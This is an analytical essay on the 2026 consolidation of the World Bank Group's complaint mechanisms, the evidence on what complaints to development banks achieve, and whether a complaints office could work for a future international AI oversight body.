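The boards asked Charles Di Leva and David Fairman to advise on whether and how to merge the mechanisms (World Bank, *Task Force Mandate*, 2026). In their March draft, they concluded that all three were working effectively overall and that there was "not a crisis". The most serious problems they found were the Panel's restrictive rules and how late the World Bank offers mediation, both of which the Board could have fixed without a merger.

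Most of the reasons given for a merger were changes elsewhere in the World Bank Group. Management had combined the environmental and social staff of the World Bank, IFC and MIGA, so one project team could have to answer to different complaint offices under different rules. The Group also wanted to finance more projects with both public and private money, and the directors had already needed a special decision to settle which office would cover the Bhutan dam. No other multilateral development bank has separate mechanisms for public and private projects.

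The draft set out three options:

- **Option 1** would keep the three offices but give them a common web portal, more shared staff and, where the Board wished, similar rules.
- **Option 2** would create one office with two equal heads. A three-member panel with a permanent chair would run investigations and a director would run mediation, and they would share the staff who receive complaints and give advice.
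- **Option 3** would put investigation, mediation and advice under one director general. The office could hire experts for each case, or it could have a standing panel of two to four experts who answered to the director general.

Option 2 had a bad precedent. The Inter-American Development Bank gave its mechanism two heads in 2010, and they clashed so often that the bank's board had to mediate. The bank later put a single director in charge. CAO's *Statement on the Draft Report* (2026) predicted similar trouble at the World Bank Group, because shared staff would have two bosses and nobody below the Board could settle a disagreement.

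The Task Force saw significant advantages in Option 3, a full merger. The Board would have one head to oversee, one administration would probably cost less than three, and the same office could handle a complaint about a jointly financed dam. But the Task Force acknowledged that much would depend on finding someone able to run such a large office, and it thought the case for merging would be weaker if joint projects remained rare.

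These reasons are stronger for the Bank than for complainants. The Task Force wrote that the choice of structure did not determine the rules on who can complain or what happens next. A villager turned away under the Panel's entry tests would gain nothing from a merged office that kept the same tests. Joint projects are the main exception. People living near one need to know which office to go to, and at present the directors may have to decide that case by case.

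CAO wanted to settle the rules before choosing a structure. It suggested Option 1 as a transitional arrangement and warned that Option 3 could disrupt open cases for some time. CAO's caution deserves some weight because Option 3 would extend CAO's own structure to the whole Group.

### Three members or one director

The Panel wanted to keep its three members and rotating chair, and to have the chair lead the merged office. The Task Force called this unworkable. A team of outside reviewers had already rejected the idea in 2024. They thought running the office would leave the chair little time for investigations, and that a person so closely identified with investigating would struggle to appear neutral about mediation.

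Having three members has advantages no matter who manages the office. They can support one another when management or a director pressures them. They can come from different regions and professions, and a report signed by three people carries more authority. Because their terms are staggered, nobody can replace them all at once. When Ferretti resigned in June 2026, CAO lost the only person in that position, whereas the Panel would still have two members if one resigned.

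The Task Force answered that it had found no evidence that CAO's heads were less independent than the Panel or that their reports were worse. It also stressed continuity, pointing out that CAO had had three heads since 1999 and the Panel fifteen chairs since 1993. A chair who serves for about two years has little time to learn how to deal with the Board or run an office. But CAO had that continuity because some of its heads stayed well beyond five years, which the new head will not be allowed to do. The merged office will therefore have less continuity than CAO had, but its head will not have to worry about reappointment.

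To avoid a power struggle, the Task Force suggested that the director general should nominate the members of any panel added to Option 3, decide whether to use them on a case, and make the final decision on every report. Such a panel could improve investigations, but it would not have preserved the existing panel, because its members could not publish a finding that the director general wanted to drop.

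Recent cases suggest that the number of people leading a mechanism matters less than either side implies. Three Panel members recommended an investigation of the Rogun dam, and CAO's single head submitted the report on Cambodia. Both resisted management, and the Board overruled both. If having three members helps, it is probably in cases outsiders never see, where a lone director might give in before a report reaches the Board.

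### The vote in June 2026

What the boards approved on 8 June was essentially Option 3. The announcement from the World Bank (2026) did not mention a panel.

Campaigners had tried to slow the decision. Hours before a Board committee discussed the merger in May, five groups published Urgewald's *We Fear the Demise of Accountability at the World Bank Group* (2026). People close to the process had apparently been saying that civil society broadly supported Option 3, which the five groups denied. They wrote that groups open to a merger had set conditions: investigations had to remain independent and the rules had to get stronger. They also objected that the Task Force had not put people harmed by projects at the centre of its work. It had interviewed some complainants about their cases and held webinars, but the groups considered this too little for such an important decision.

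They asked the Board only to go ahead with the portal and common mediation rules, and to give the Panel and CAO's investigators a year to propose how to combine their work. They conceded that a three-member panel might not be critical in future. Since the Task Force had found no urgency, the Board could have waited a year. Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel made a similar point about the draft in the group's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms*, saying that integration "isn't strictly needed" and that the question was whether it would improve outcomes.

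The Bank published the Task Force's final report only after the vote. Dustin Schäfer of the German campaign group Urgewald, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the Panel, complained in an article for Bretton Woods Project that this had prevented outsiders from checking what had changed since the draft. He also thought the staff of the three mechanisms had had far too small a role. The same article quotes Daniel Bradlow, who proposed an ombudsman for the Bank in 1993 and is now at the University of Pretoria. His test for an independent investigation unit is that the Board appoints it, it reports only to the Board, and management has no say in its operations.

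### Choosing the first director general

On paper, the new post meets the first two parts of Bradlow's test, because the boards will appoint the director general, who will report to them. CAO's recruitment announcement does not mention nomination by the president, a step the Task Force's draft had kept. If the president has no role, the head of the merged office will be more independent of management than CAO's head was.

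The announcement also does not specify who sits on the selection committee. A week after the vote, 60 organisations wrote a letter asking for civil society to have a formal role (Accountability Counsel, *60 Civil Society Organizations Call on the World Bank Group*, 2026). In the version in Eurodad's *CSOs call on the World Bank Group*, they warn that they will judge the process by the standard in CAO's policy, which gives civil society a place. The Task Force's draft had recommended the same.

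The groups have good reason to care who becomes director general. Villagers will rarely know who holds the post, but they often rely on campaigners to tell them whether an office is worth approaching. Companies and borrowing governments could object that campaigners who help bring complaints should not help choose the person who decides them. CAO's policy addresses this objection by also including business representatives and leaving the final decision to the Board.

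### Who writes the rules

The third part of Bradlow's test depends on a policy that did not exist when the boards voted. The Task Force's draft proposed that a working group write it, chaired jointly by the new director general and management, as happened with CAO's policy in 2021. The Board would then approve the text. Management's staff will have to work with the policy, and they know where earlier rules caused confusion. But they would also help decide when the office could investigate them, and could get limits written into the policy that they would otherwise have to argue for in each case. In its announcement, the World Bank promises only Board oversight and consultation, and does not say who will draft the text.

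CAO objected in particular to the Task Force's proposal that staff who receive complaints for management share information with those who receive them for the independent office, so that no complaint got lost. CAO said this could let either side steer complainants or expose them to retaliation, and doubted that anyone could write adequate safeguards.

The Board can also narrow an office's reach through agreements separate from the office's own policy. The World Bank has agreed with several other development banks that some jointly financed projects will follow only one lender's environmental and social rules. Stephanie Amoako and Megan Pearson point out in *At the World Bank, "Efficiency" is Code for "Weak Accountability"* (TriplePundit, 2026) that people harmed by such a project can then complain only to that lender's mechanism. This spares the borrower from following two sets of rules,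 but complainants lose access to the other lender's mechanism, and the one that remains may have stricter eligibility rules or weaker powers.

### What "non-regression" promises

The boards answer most of these worries with the principle of non-regression. In October 2025 Parameswaran Iyer, the executive director for India, promised campaigners "no dilution, no regression", according to Devex's *World Bank pledges 'no regression' as it weighs accountability overhaul*. The boards repeated the commitment when they approved the merger.

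The principle is hard to apply where the mechanisms differ. A common rule on opening investigations would either end CAO's freedom to act without a complaint or the Board's permission, or extend that freedom to public projects, which some borrowing governments would probably resist. Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve* asks the Group to at least match CAO's power to start cases. The directors could avoid the choice by keeping separate rules for public and private projects under the same director general. The Task Force correctly described this as a "no regression" option, but it would leave most of the Panel's weaknesses in place.

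Non-regression, which Schäfer calls "a floor, not an aspiration", may offer only weak protection. Two weeks after the merger vote, the Board suspended CAO's microfinance cases without having to amend CAO's policy. A new policy could preserve every power CAO has and still let the directors decide which subjects those powers cover.

It is equally difficult for a policy to guarantee good conduct by managers. In comments on the draft, the Bank Information Center argued that the Task Force had paid too little attention to whether managers cooperate with investigations and carry out action plans promptly. Even a well-protected director general would depend on managers for both.

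### Where the merger stood in December 2026

The boards had settled the new office's structure and the terms of its top job, but had not chosen who would hold it. Applications for the job closed on 3 September, and by early December the World Bank Group appeared not to have announced an appointment. Neither the merger announcement nor the recruitment notice names an interim head. The new office has no cases yet because the three existing mechanisms are still handling them.

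The policy was also still in development on 1 October, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation. The Task Force's draft proposed eventually moving open cases to the merged office but keeping them under the rules that applied when they were accepted.

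## What complaints have changed, according to the evidence

A complaint can affect the people who filed it, the project they complained about, and the way the institution handles later projects, but it does not always affect all three. In Liberia, farmers, charcoal makers and workers complained about a biomass company financed by OPIC, a US government lender. According to *Accountability in action or inaction?*, the complaint led to policy changes, but the company failed and sold its assets, and remedy for the people it had harmed "remained elusive". In Haiti, farmers who had lost their land to an industrial park negotiated with the help of the Inter-American Development Bank's complaint mechanism. By 2025, more than 50 families had replacement land, and hundreds had received business training, farm equipment or vocational training.

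### What would count as evidence

Good evidence that a complaint helped the people who filed it would include independent confirmation of what they received and an estimate of what they would have received without complaining. Evidence that it changed the project would need to show a change the developer would not have made anyway. Evidence that it changed the institution would need to show different outcomes in later projects, such as fewer families evicted without payment. A new guidance note for staff is weaker evidence because staff may ignore it.

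It is hard to estimate what would have happened without a complaint, because people do not complain at random. The projects they complain about are probably worse than average, so a simple comparison with other projects could make complaints look useless or even harmful. Comparing successful complaints with unsuccessful ones could overstate the effect of complaining if the offices tend to accept strong cases that management would have had to deal with anyway. The effects of complaints are also hard to separate from those of protests, press coverage and lobbying, which often happen at the same time, as they did over the road in Uganda.

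A complaint mechanism can prevent harm without anyone filing a complaint, but no record shows this effect. For example, staff may prepare a dam project more carefully because they fear an investigation, sparing people downstream from harm.

Researchers could better judge whether complaints cause changes by comparing complaints that just met a filing deadline with those that just missed it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. But each office receives so few complaints that the comparison would probably include only a handful of cases.

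### What happens to 100 complaints

Accountability Counsel's researchers searched the public records of 2,270 complaints filed by the end of 2022 for commitments, meaning explicit promises by a bank or its client to correct, repair or prevent something. They found at least one commitment in 15 per cent of closed complaints. In 10 per cent, the bank or client had fully completed at least one (Tsutsui 2025, *A mirror and a map for the next generation of Accountability Mechanisms*). Among complaints that the mechanisms had found eligible, the shares were 46 and 31 per cent.

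Together these percentages imply that about 32 of every 100 closed complaints passed the entry tests.

| Stage | Complaints remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Closed complaints | 100 | – |
| Found eligible | about 32 | about 68 |
| Led to at least one commitment | 15 | about 17 |
| At least one commitment completed | 10 | 5 |

More than two thirds of complaints fail the eligibility tests, so easier eligibility rules could help more complainants than better action plans would. But this depends on why complaints fail. Some concern projects that the bank never financed, and no rule change would help those people. Others, such as the complaint about the Rogun dam, fail on a technicality.

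A complaint that ends early may still have achieved something, because management may settle the problem informally or the office may refer it to someone who can. The researchers counted only commitments from formal investigations or mediation, but they acknowledge that informal solutions make up a substantial share of good outcomes. The Panel is as likely to close a complaint outside its formal process as within it.

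The study's figures are not fully consistent. The share of closed complaints with a commitment is 15 per cent in its summary, 14 per cent (255 of 1,796) in its main text and 13 per cent (280 of 2,147) in its appendix. The gap is larger for eligible complaints with a completed commitment, which the summary puts at 31 per cent and the main text at 43 per cent (193 of 448). The main text includes complaints that a mechanism later merged with others, which may explain part of this gap. But it also reports only 174 closed complaints with a completed commitment, so 193 looks too high unless some of those cases were still open. By any of these counts, most complaints led to no recorded commitment.

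### What the banks and their clients promised

The 10 per cent figure is generous in one respect, because a complaint counts as a success if the bank or client kept just one promise. A bank could meet that test by rewriting a staff manual as promised, even if the complainants were paid nothing.

The researchers tracked 1,758 commitments, of which banks and clients had completed 900. The largest category, with 331 commitments, was changes to how the bank or the project's managers work, such as new procedures, guidance and training. Compensation accounted for 115. The study records 35 completed promises of cash, so fewer than 2 per cent of closed complaints can have ended in a recorded cash payment. Some confidential settlements probably included payments that the researchers could not see.

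Promises that depend only on the bank are easier to keep. Banks and clients completed 61 per cent of the promised changes to management and procedures, 46 per cent of the compensation commitments and 40 per cent of the commitments to restore people's livelihoods. A bank can decide to rewrite its own procedures, but restoring a fisherman's income may take years and require the cooperation of a company or government that did not want to pay.

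Mediation produced 50 of the 69 commitments to pay cash, while investigations produced 169 of the 176 commitments to change a bank's procedures. An investigation may therefore do more to protect other people from the same harm, which several interviewees said was one of their aims.

### Differences between mechanisms

The study's appendix lists the status of commitments at each office. It omits the European Investment Bank, which the researchers excluded from most of their analysis because it publishes so little about outcomes.

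| Mechanism | Commitments | Completed | In progress or planned | Cancelled or incomplete | Status unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAO (IFC and MIGA) | 553 | 50% | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| Inspection Panel (World Bank) | 412 | 69% | 6% | 22% | 3% |
| Inter-American Development Bank | 185 | 41% | 29% | 21% | 9% |
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | 147 | 69% | 19% | 5% | 6% |
| Asian Development Bank | 143 | 36% | 15% | 20% | 29% |
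| African Development Bank | 87 | 13% | 18% | 24% | 45% |
| UN Development Programme | 67 | 27% | 43% | 0% | 30% |
| DEG, FMO and Proparco | 21 | 24% | 67% | 10% | 0% |

Nobody outside the African bank knows what happened to almost half its commitments, so its low completion rate of 13 per cent may understate its record. The Asian bank has a similar problem, but it completed 51 per cent of the commitments whose status is known, about the same as CAO. The UN Development Programme and the three European lenders had many commitments still in progress. A ranking based on this table would therefore partly reflect how much the offices publish and how old their cases are.

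The Panel's 69 per cent is surprisingly high, given that the Panel cannot monitor an action plan without the Board's permission. One reason may be that Panel cases came only from investigations until the Bank began offering mediation, so the promises tended to be internal changes that the Bank could make by itself. Bank management also usually supplied the information about what it had completed, which may have raised the figure.

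Management and complainants can give very different accounts of what a complaint achieved, as they did in the case of a Maasai community in Kenya. The community had to move for the Olkaria geothermal project, financed by the World Bank and the European Investment Bank, and the Panel found several deficiencies in the resettlement. Bank management later reported that it had completed every action in its plan, including five more houses for families the first resettlement had missed. Community members told the researchers that 14 families had needed houses and that the ones built were inadequate. They also alleged that the power company had paid people 40,000 shillings each to say the work was finished. The study does not establish who is right, but the case counts as a success in any tally based on the Bank's documents.

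Regional results also depend on how one measures success. Complaints from East Asia and the Pacific are more likely than those from most other regions to lead to at least one completed commitment. But only 35 per cent of the commitments made there were complete, the lowest share of any region.

### What complainants told the researchers

The interviews fill some gaps in the documents. Most interviewees were complainants or their advocates, and their 25 complaints had gone to ten institutions. In half of those complaints, people said the office or bank had not followed up properly after the report or agreement. About a quarter of interviewees praised the monitoring. One, discussing a case about a motorway in Morocco, said the developer would have done nothing without it.

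Complaining can also make people's lives worse. Interviewees reported retaliation, violence or threats in 21 of the 25 complaints. In Ecuador, a community leader fled the country after receiving death threats. In some other places, including around Phnom Penh's airport, people said threats had diminished after the mechanism or the bank became involved. A study that counts only commitments misses both of these effects.

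Most interviewees said they would complain again, even though the process had not fully repaired the harm. The researchers attribute this to a lack of alternatives. That seems plausible, but people may also have valued being heard or thought a poor result was better than none.

The interviewees were unusual among complainants. At least 23 of the 25 complaints had reached an investigation or mediation, which most complaints never do, so the sample probably leaves out most early rejections. Campaign groups had usually helped the interviewees and often put the researchers in touch with them. The researchers also avoided interviewing some people because it could have reopened a trauma, so some of the worst experiences are probably missing too.

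Accountability Counsel has an interest in showing that the present system falls short, because it wants the mechanisms to have stronger powers. But it also supports complainants, so it has reason to show that complaining is worthwhile, and its main figures are based on documents the banks published.

### Other counts of success

An academic study, Park (2019), tracked claims to six mechanisms up to the end of 2016. The offices had received 821 claims and registered 422. They investigated 118, and 56 led to a finding of non-compliance followed by monitoring. Mediation led to a monitored agreement for 43 claims. Some claims may appear in both groups, so at most 12 per cent of those received reached either outcome, close to Accountability Counsel's 13 to 15 per cent.

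Graham and Zvobgo (2018), in *The World Bank as an Enforcer of Human Rights*, report much more favourable results. They coded 239 Panel and CAO cases that had ended by May 2017, and found some positive outcome for complainants in 42 per cent of Panel cases and 61 per cent of CAO cases. Most of the difference probably comes from definitions, because they counted a formal acknowledgment of harm as a success, whereas Accountability Counsel counted only promises to act. They also seem to have started from a narrower group of complaints, since Park lists 374 claims to the two offices by the end of 2016, of which the offices registered 253.

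Both results can be right, because the odds are better once the Panel or CAO has taken up a case. Someone still deciding whether to complain faces something like the lower odds.

Graham and Zvobgo also tested which factors were associated with success, using a statistical model that controlled for the type of project, the issues and the region. When a non-governmental organisation (NGO) had filed or signed the complaint, the estimated chance of a change to the project was 47 per cent, compared with 32 per cent otherwise, and the chance of compensation was 25 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent. Complaints from indigenous communities had a 64 per cent chance of changing the project, compared with 30 per cent for others. The World Bank has stricter rules for projects that affect indigenous peoples, so there are more possible breaches for complainants to cite.

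Accountability Counsel's figures show a similar gap. Its appendix and charts imply that about 41 per cent of complaints with confirmed support from a civil society group led to a commitment, compared with about 9 per cent of the rest. Most of the advantage was in obtaining commitments, since banks and their clients completed 53 per cent of them in supported cases and 48 per cent in the others.

Graham and Zvobgo tried to find out how much of this advantage comes from writing better complaints and how much from choosing stronger cases. They scored each complaint on seven basic features, such as whether it cited a specific Bank rule and explained how the breach caused harm. NGO-backed complaints scored much higher, but the better scores accounted for only part of their success. The rest had to come from choosing strong cases or from pressure outside the formal process, and NGO staff said they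 did both. In the published version, *The World Bank as an enforcer of human rights*, Zvobgo and Graham (2020) conclude that the link between NGO support and success is perhaps mainly due to NGOs screening for strong cases.

### The first case: Arun III

The Panel's first case did the most to give it a reputation for stopping projects. In the early 1990s Nepal planned Arun III, a 201-megawatt hydropower plant in a remote eastern valley. It would have cost about $1 billion, roughly the government's annual spending, and needed an access road of about 120 kilometres. The World Bank intended to lend $175 million and bring in other donors.

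Nepali critics were concerned about the people and forests along the road and the river. They also objected that a poor country would be putting most of its money for electricity into a single plant when it could build smaller ones with local engineers. In October 1994, weeks after the Panel opened, a Kathmandu coalition called the Arun Concerned Group filed a complaint.

The Panel recommended an investigation, and the Board authorised one in February 1995, limited to the Bank's rules on environmental assessment, resettlement and indigenous peoples. The Panel reported that summer that staff had not fully followed those rules. It also doubted whether Nepal could carry out management's proposed remedies. In August James Wolfensohn, who had become the Bank's president two months earlier, withdrew the Bank's support, saying the project was too risky for Nepal.

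Bretton Woods Project's *New book examines key bank accountability mechanism* (2003) lists the cancellation as an impact of the Panel's work. The timing supports that, and so does the Panel's focus on whether Nepal could manage the project. But Wolfensohn was new and had no stake in his predecessor's decision, Nepal had elected a new government with misgivings about the terms, and campaigners had been attacking the economics of the dam for years. The main reason Wolfensohn gave was also broader than the rules the Panel had examined. The investigation probably made it easier to cancel a project that was already in trouble, though nobody can know whether the dam would have gone ahead without the complaint.

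It is even harder to say whether the cancellation was good for Nepal. The country later had years of long power cuts, which supporters of the dam blame on the Bank's withdrawal. Opponents reply that Nepal added capacity faster and more cheaply through smaller plants. Families in the valley escaped the disruption for a time. But in 2018 Nepal and India inaugurated work on a 900-megawatt plant with the same name on the same river, to be built by an Indian state company.

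### How often complaints stop or change a project

Cancellations like Arun III are rare. *Are Complaints Delivering Remedy?* (Araabi, 2023) lists 1,225 commitments from 264 complaints that had ended in an agreement or a published investigation report. One was a promise to cancel a project, 23 were to scale one back and seven were to suspend one temporarily, which together made up about 2.5 per cent of the commitments. Accountability Counsel's later study, which covers more complaints, lists three cancellations and three suspensions among the 900 completed commitments.

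These counts miss some of the best-known cases, because a search of action plans for promises can miss projects that the bank or the government dropped. China, for example, dropped the Qinghai resettlement before the Bank's Board could impose conditions on it. The true number of cancellations is therefore higher, but neither source suggests that it is large.

Smaller changes are more common. The 2025 study found 123 commitments to change a project, of which banks and clients had completed 64. Of those, 43 changed how the client operated, for example its system for managing environmental risks. Graham and Zvobgo's higher rates of "project change" include added safeguards and monitoring as well as redesigns and cancellations. The Bretton Woods Project reports that complaints led to higher compensation for people near the Singrauli power stations in India and to measures to reduce the harm from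 the Yacyretá dam on the border of Argentina and Paraguay.

Most complaints therefore do not stop the project. Many complainants do not consider this a failure, because they want the electricity or the jobs. Stopping a project can also hurt them. In Rawalpindi, Pakistan, people complained that a sewage project had taken land in breach of the Asian Development Bank's rules. The bank cancelled the loan and lost any leverage over how the government treated the people who had already lost land. Interviewees in six of Accountability Counsel's 25 complaints described similar early exits that left them with unresolved problems.

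### Changes inside the institution

Castro de la Mata, the Panel's chairman during the Ugandan road case, thought the policies the Panel had changed were a greater legacy than its individual cases. In Devex's *World Bank Inspection Panel chairman*, an interview at the end of his term, he cited that case and another about gender-based violence, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, after which the Bank wrote guidelines and hired experts. Current and former insiders tend to agree. In *Glass Half-Full or Glass Half-Empty?*, a thirty-year review by Panel members and staff, Kunanayagam, Goldsmith and colleagues (2023) quote an observer who called the Panel "a stroke of a genius". They know the cases well, but they are judging their own work.

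The World Bank Group Task Force reached a similar conclusion from outside. After reviewing nine recent cases and interviewing managers, directors and others, it found that several Panel and CAO investigations had led the institutions to refine how they manage environmental and social harm. It found that the Panel's general reports on lessons from its cases had had limited impact. The assessment was qualitative and did not try to measure whether later projects did less harm.

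Mark Buntaine, a political scientist, tried to measure a change in the institutions' conduct. For his doctoral thesis, *Caught in the Middle* (2011), he and a team coded 960 project evaluations, 174 country programme evaluations and 74 complaints at four development banks. He also interviewed 54 of the banks' staff. One of his questions was whether a World Bank borrower that had been through an investigation was less likely to face another complaint, since this might mean the Bank had learned from the first. He estimated each country's chance of attracting an environmental complaint in a given year between 1994 and 2007, accounting for its record on safeguards, its number of environmental groups and the number of risky projects the Bank had recently financed there.

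Across all countries, he found that a past investigation did not predict fewer later complaints. However, India strongly influenced this result, having been the subject of four complaints about environmental damage, more than any other country. When he left India out, a past investigation did predict fewer later complaints, and he took this as a sign that the Bank had learned.

That interpretation is possible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. India had the most complaints about Bank projects, so leaving it out removes the clearest case of a country where complaints continued. Complaints could also have fallen because people saw their neighbours complain, wait for years and get little. With so few complaints in the data, a handful more or fewer could change the result.

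Buntaine also found that countries where projects drew complaints tended to have better records on safeguards and more environmental groups than other borrowers. People complain where they are free to organise and know their rights, and governments in those places are often more capable. A bank that relied only on complaints would therefore learn too little about its worst projects.

Park doubts that the lessons have changed the incentives of individual staff, which she says still favour lending over project performance. Buntaine concluded from interviews that formal evaluations had not given staff a reason to favour projects with a good record. Staff used information about past performance when it helped them get the next loan approved faster, for example by steering them away from countries where environmental problems had caused long delays.

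### Do complaints scare banks away from useful projects?

The Panel costs little compared with a single large loan. If fear of complaints kept the Bank from financing one good power station, the loss could far exceed the Panel's budget, and so could the gain from keeping the Bank out of one disastrous project. The Panel's effect on lending therefore matters more in weighing its costs and benefits than the cost of its investigations.

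Since the Panel began, borrowing governments and some Bank insiders have worried that complaints would discourage useful projects. Shihata, the Bank's former general counsel, described the perceived danger that staff would focus so much on following rules that they stopped taking useful risks. Governments might also avoid the Bank because a complaint turns a domestic dispute into an international one. Roads, dams and power lines are the projects most likely to provoke complaints, and poor countries need them. If a government finds the money elsewhere, as China did for the Qinghai project, the people nearby may lose the protection of the Bank's rules.

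Buntaine's interviews offer some support for this. The World Bank and the African Development Bank had planned to finance Gibe III, a large hydropower dam in Ethiopia. A campaign group, the International Rivers Network, demanded more environmental studies. The African bank was ready to proceed without them, but the World Bank insisted on them, and eventually neither the World Bank nor Ethiopia wanted to continue working together. One African bank official told Buntaine that the World Bank was always afraid of such groups, while staff at the African bank were "not afraid". Ethiopia still built the dam, using other funding.

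Gibe III is evidence that campaigners and safeguards can lead the World Bank to lose a project, but it is weaker evidence of what complaints can do. The Bank's own rules require it to assess a dam's effects, so it might have insisted on the studies even without the Panel. Buntaine found that both the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank financed fewer environmentally risky projects in countries with a poor safeguard record, and he traced this mainly to the extra work and delay that safeguards cause there.

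He also tested the fear of complaints more directly, by asking whether the banks became less likely to approve risky projects in a country after an investigation there, and whether they lent less for those they did approve. In his thesis he concluded that the banks had responded by carrying out safeguards better and had not generally avoided risky projects. This is probably because complaints tended to concern countries that were able to improve.

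His later work may point to a larger effect on lending. Graham and Zvobgo cite his 2015 article as evidence that campaigners' use of the Panel and CAO had changed the World Bank's lending patterns. Such a change may reflect learning rather than harmful timidity. For example, if the Bank lends less for dams in a country where an investigation has just found that nobody paid the displaced families, it may be learning what the Panel's founders wanted it to learn. In *Giving Aid Effectively*, Buntaine argues that moving away from projects with a bad record is the most important way to make aid work better.

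To show that complaints do harm, critics would need evidence that fear of complaints led the Bank to give up projects whose benefits outweighed their costs and any harm to people living nearby. The available studies do not show this. They measure how much the banks lent for risky projects, which is weak evidence of the value of the ones they turned down.

Widespread fear of the Panel also seems somewhat unlikely because it receives only a handful of complaints a year about a portfolio of well over a thousand projects. The Task Force found that this rate was low compared with other development banks. A member of staff could spend a career at the Bank without facing an investigation. Staff who work on large dams or resettlement run a higher risk, and the prospect of a complaint probably does give them another reason for caution. One painful case can also influence colleagues who were never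 involved. But staff still have strong incentives to lend, and Buntaine's findings suggest that they more often avoid risky projects because of the time it takes to prepare them properly.

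## Could people affected by an international AI body use such a mechanism?

The development banks' complaint offices examine decisions about projects in particular places. But international work on AI has so far produced mostly meetings, reports and declarations, and few people could show that one of these had harmed them. That may change soon, because in November 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister both called for international arrangements that would include independent checks on AI. A body that checks AI systems can make mistakes that hurt people.

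No international AI body appears to have an office where people can complain about its decisions. Claims about how such an office would work are therefore inferences from the banks' record and from a UN office that reviews sanctions.

### The bodies that exist and the ones leaders want

The UN has two AI bodies. According to UN India, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI brings together 40 experts to give governments shared evidence. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a page from the UN information centre UNRIC, reports that the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every country, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

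On 16 July, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish a third body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. In *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), Xinhua, China's state news agency, lists aims such as promoting cooperation and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. The article mentions no power to test or license AI systems.

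At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

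A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would keep AI under human control, make developers disclose risks and incidents, let independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

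These plans mainly concern cooperation between governments. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres said "every nation needs a seat at the table" when the Shanghai organisation was launched. But a government's seat does little for people whose complaint is partly about their own government, for example because it bought the AI system that harmed them. India had a seat at the World Bank while villagers on the Narmada were losing their homes.

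### Who could be harmed, and by what

An international body that only gives advice is unlikely to cause harm that anyone could trace to it. If the Scientific Panel underestimated a risk, governments might regulate too little, but they would have made that choice themselves. Outside experts could correct the Panel's mistakes better than a complaints office could.

A body that sets standards has more influence. A weak standard could leave people exposed to dangerous products, and an overly strict one could keep small developers out of a market. But a standard usually takes effect only when a government or company adopts it, and they may change it first.

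Evaluation is different because other people may rely on the result. A health ministry might buy a system because an international body had tested it, and patients could then be harmed by a defect that the tests should have caught. Developers could also lose sales if the body wrongly gave their systems a poor result. Guterres has said that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology". But a mistake by a shared evaluator would also reach every country that accepted its results.

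Licensing would have the largest effects. Refusing a licence could put a developer out of business or deprive a country of a useful system, and granting one carelessly could expose millions of people to harm. As reported, neither Guterres's call nor Burnham's includes licensing. Participants at the Barbados summit did urge support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, which might be hard to enforce without some power to restrict those models.

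They also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI, so that poorer countries would have some computing power. These pools would need data centres, and people living nearby could lose land or have to compete for water and electricity. Their complaints would closely resemble those that development banks already receive. If one of these banks financed a data centre, its neighbours might be able to use the bank's existing complaint office.

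### What the banks' model needs

The Inspection Panel can judge Bank staff because the Bank wrote rules for them. An AI body would also need rules for its own conduct, separate from standards for developers. A standard might require a developer to test a medical system for errors without specifying what the body's examiners must check before they approve it. Examiners would want discretion because AI changes quickly and last year's tests may be useless. A sensible compromise would be to fix the procedure but let the tests change. The rules could specify which tests staff must complete and who may waive one, and require reasons for each waiver.

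#### Finding the decision and the people

Complainants also need to find the decision they object to. A World Bank loan has a date, a Board vote and a file. A certificate for an AI system could be as easy to trace, but only if it specified the exact version, since developers keep changing their products.

Secrecy makes such a mechanism harder to use. An evaluator has good reasons not to publish everything, because developers could train a system to pass a test they had seen, and attackers might learn from detailed results what a system can help them do. The evaluator could still publish the system's version, the date and the names of the tests that staff completed. Without that information, someone harmed by the system might never learn that an international body had approved it.

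It can also be hard to identify who has been affected. Surveyors can count the houses a reservoir will flood. Some harm from AI is just as easy to locate, such as bad advice given to a clinic's patients. Other harm is spread across whole societies. Guterres told the Security Council that AI-driven falsehoods had fuelled polarisation and weakened trust in institutions. Probably everyone in a polarised country is somewhat worse off, but any two residents would find it hard to show how a particular system had harmed them.

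Some cases fall in between. Burnham said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, suggested that AI tools had enabled it. People whose benefits stopped because of such an attack would know they had lost money, but they probably wouldn't know which system the attackers had used or whether anyone had certified it.

Borders would matter even more for people affected by AI than they did for the people downstream of the Rogun dam. A developer in one country can sell a system to a company in a second country whose customers live in a third. An office that accepted complaints only from people in the country where the developer applied for approval would exclude most of those at risk.

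#### Showing that the mistake mattered

Complainants would have to link their harm to the body's mistake. The mistake would usually lead to harm only through the actions of others: the developer who built the AI system, the organisation that used it, and perhaps a criminal who misused it. The body could always argue that one of them was the real cause.

An AI investigator might, however, have one advantage over the Panel in Uganda. The Panel could not repeat the construction of the road to Fort Portal under proper supervision to see whether the contractor's workers behaved better. If an AI evaluator skips a test, an investigator can run it later on the same version of the system, provided someone has kept a working copy. That could show fairly directly whether the test would have revealed the problem. It would not show what the developer would have done about the problem, and if certification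 was voluntary, the developer might have released the system anyway.

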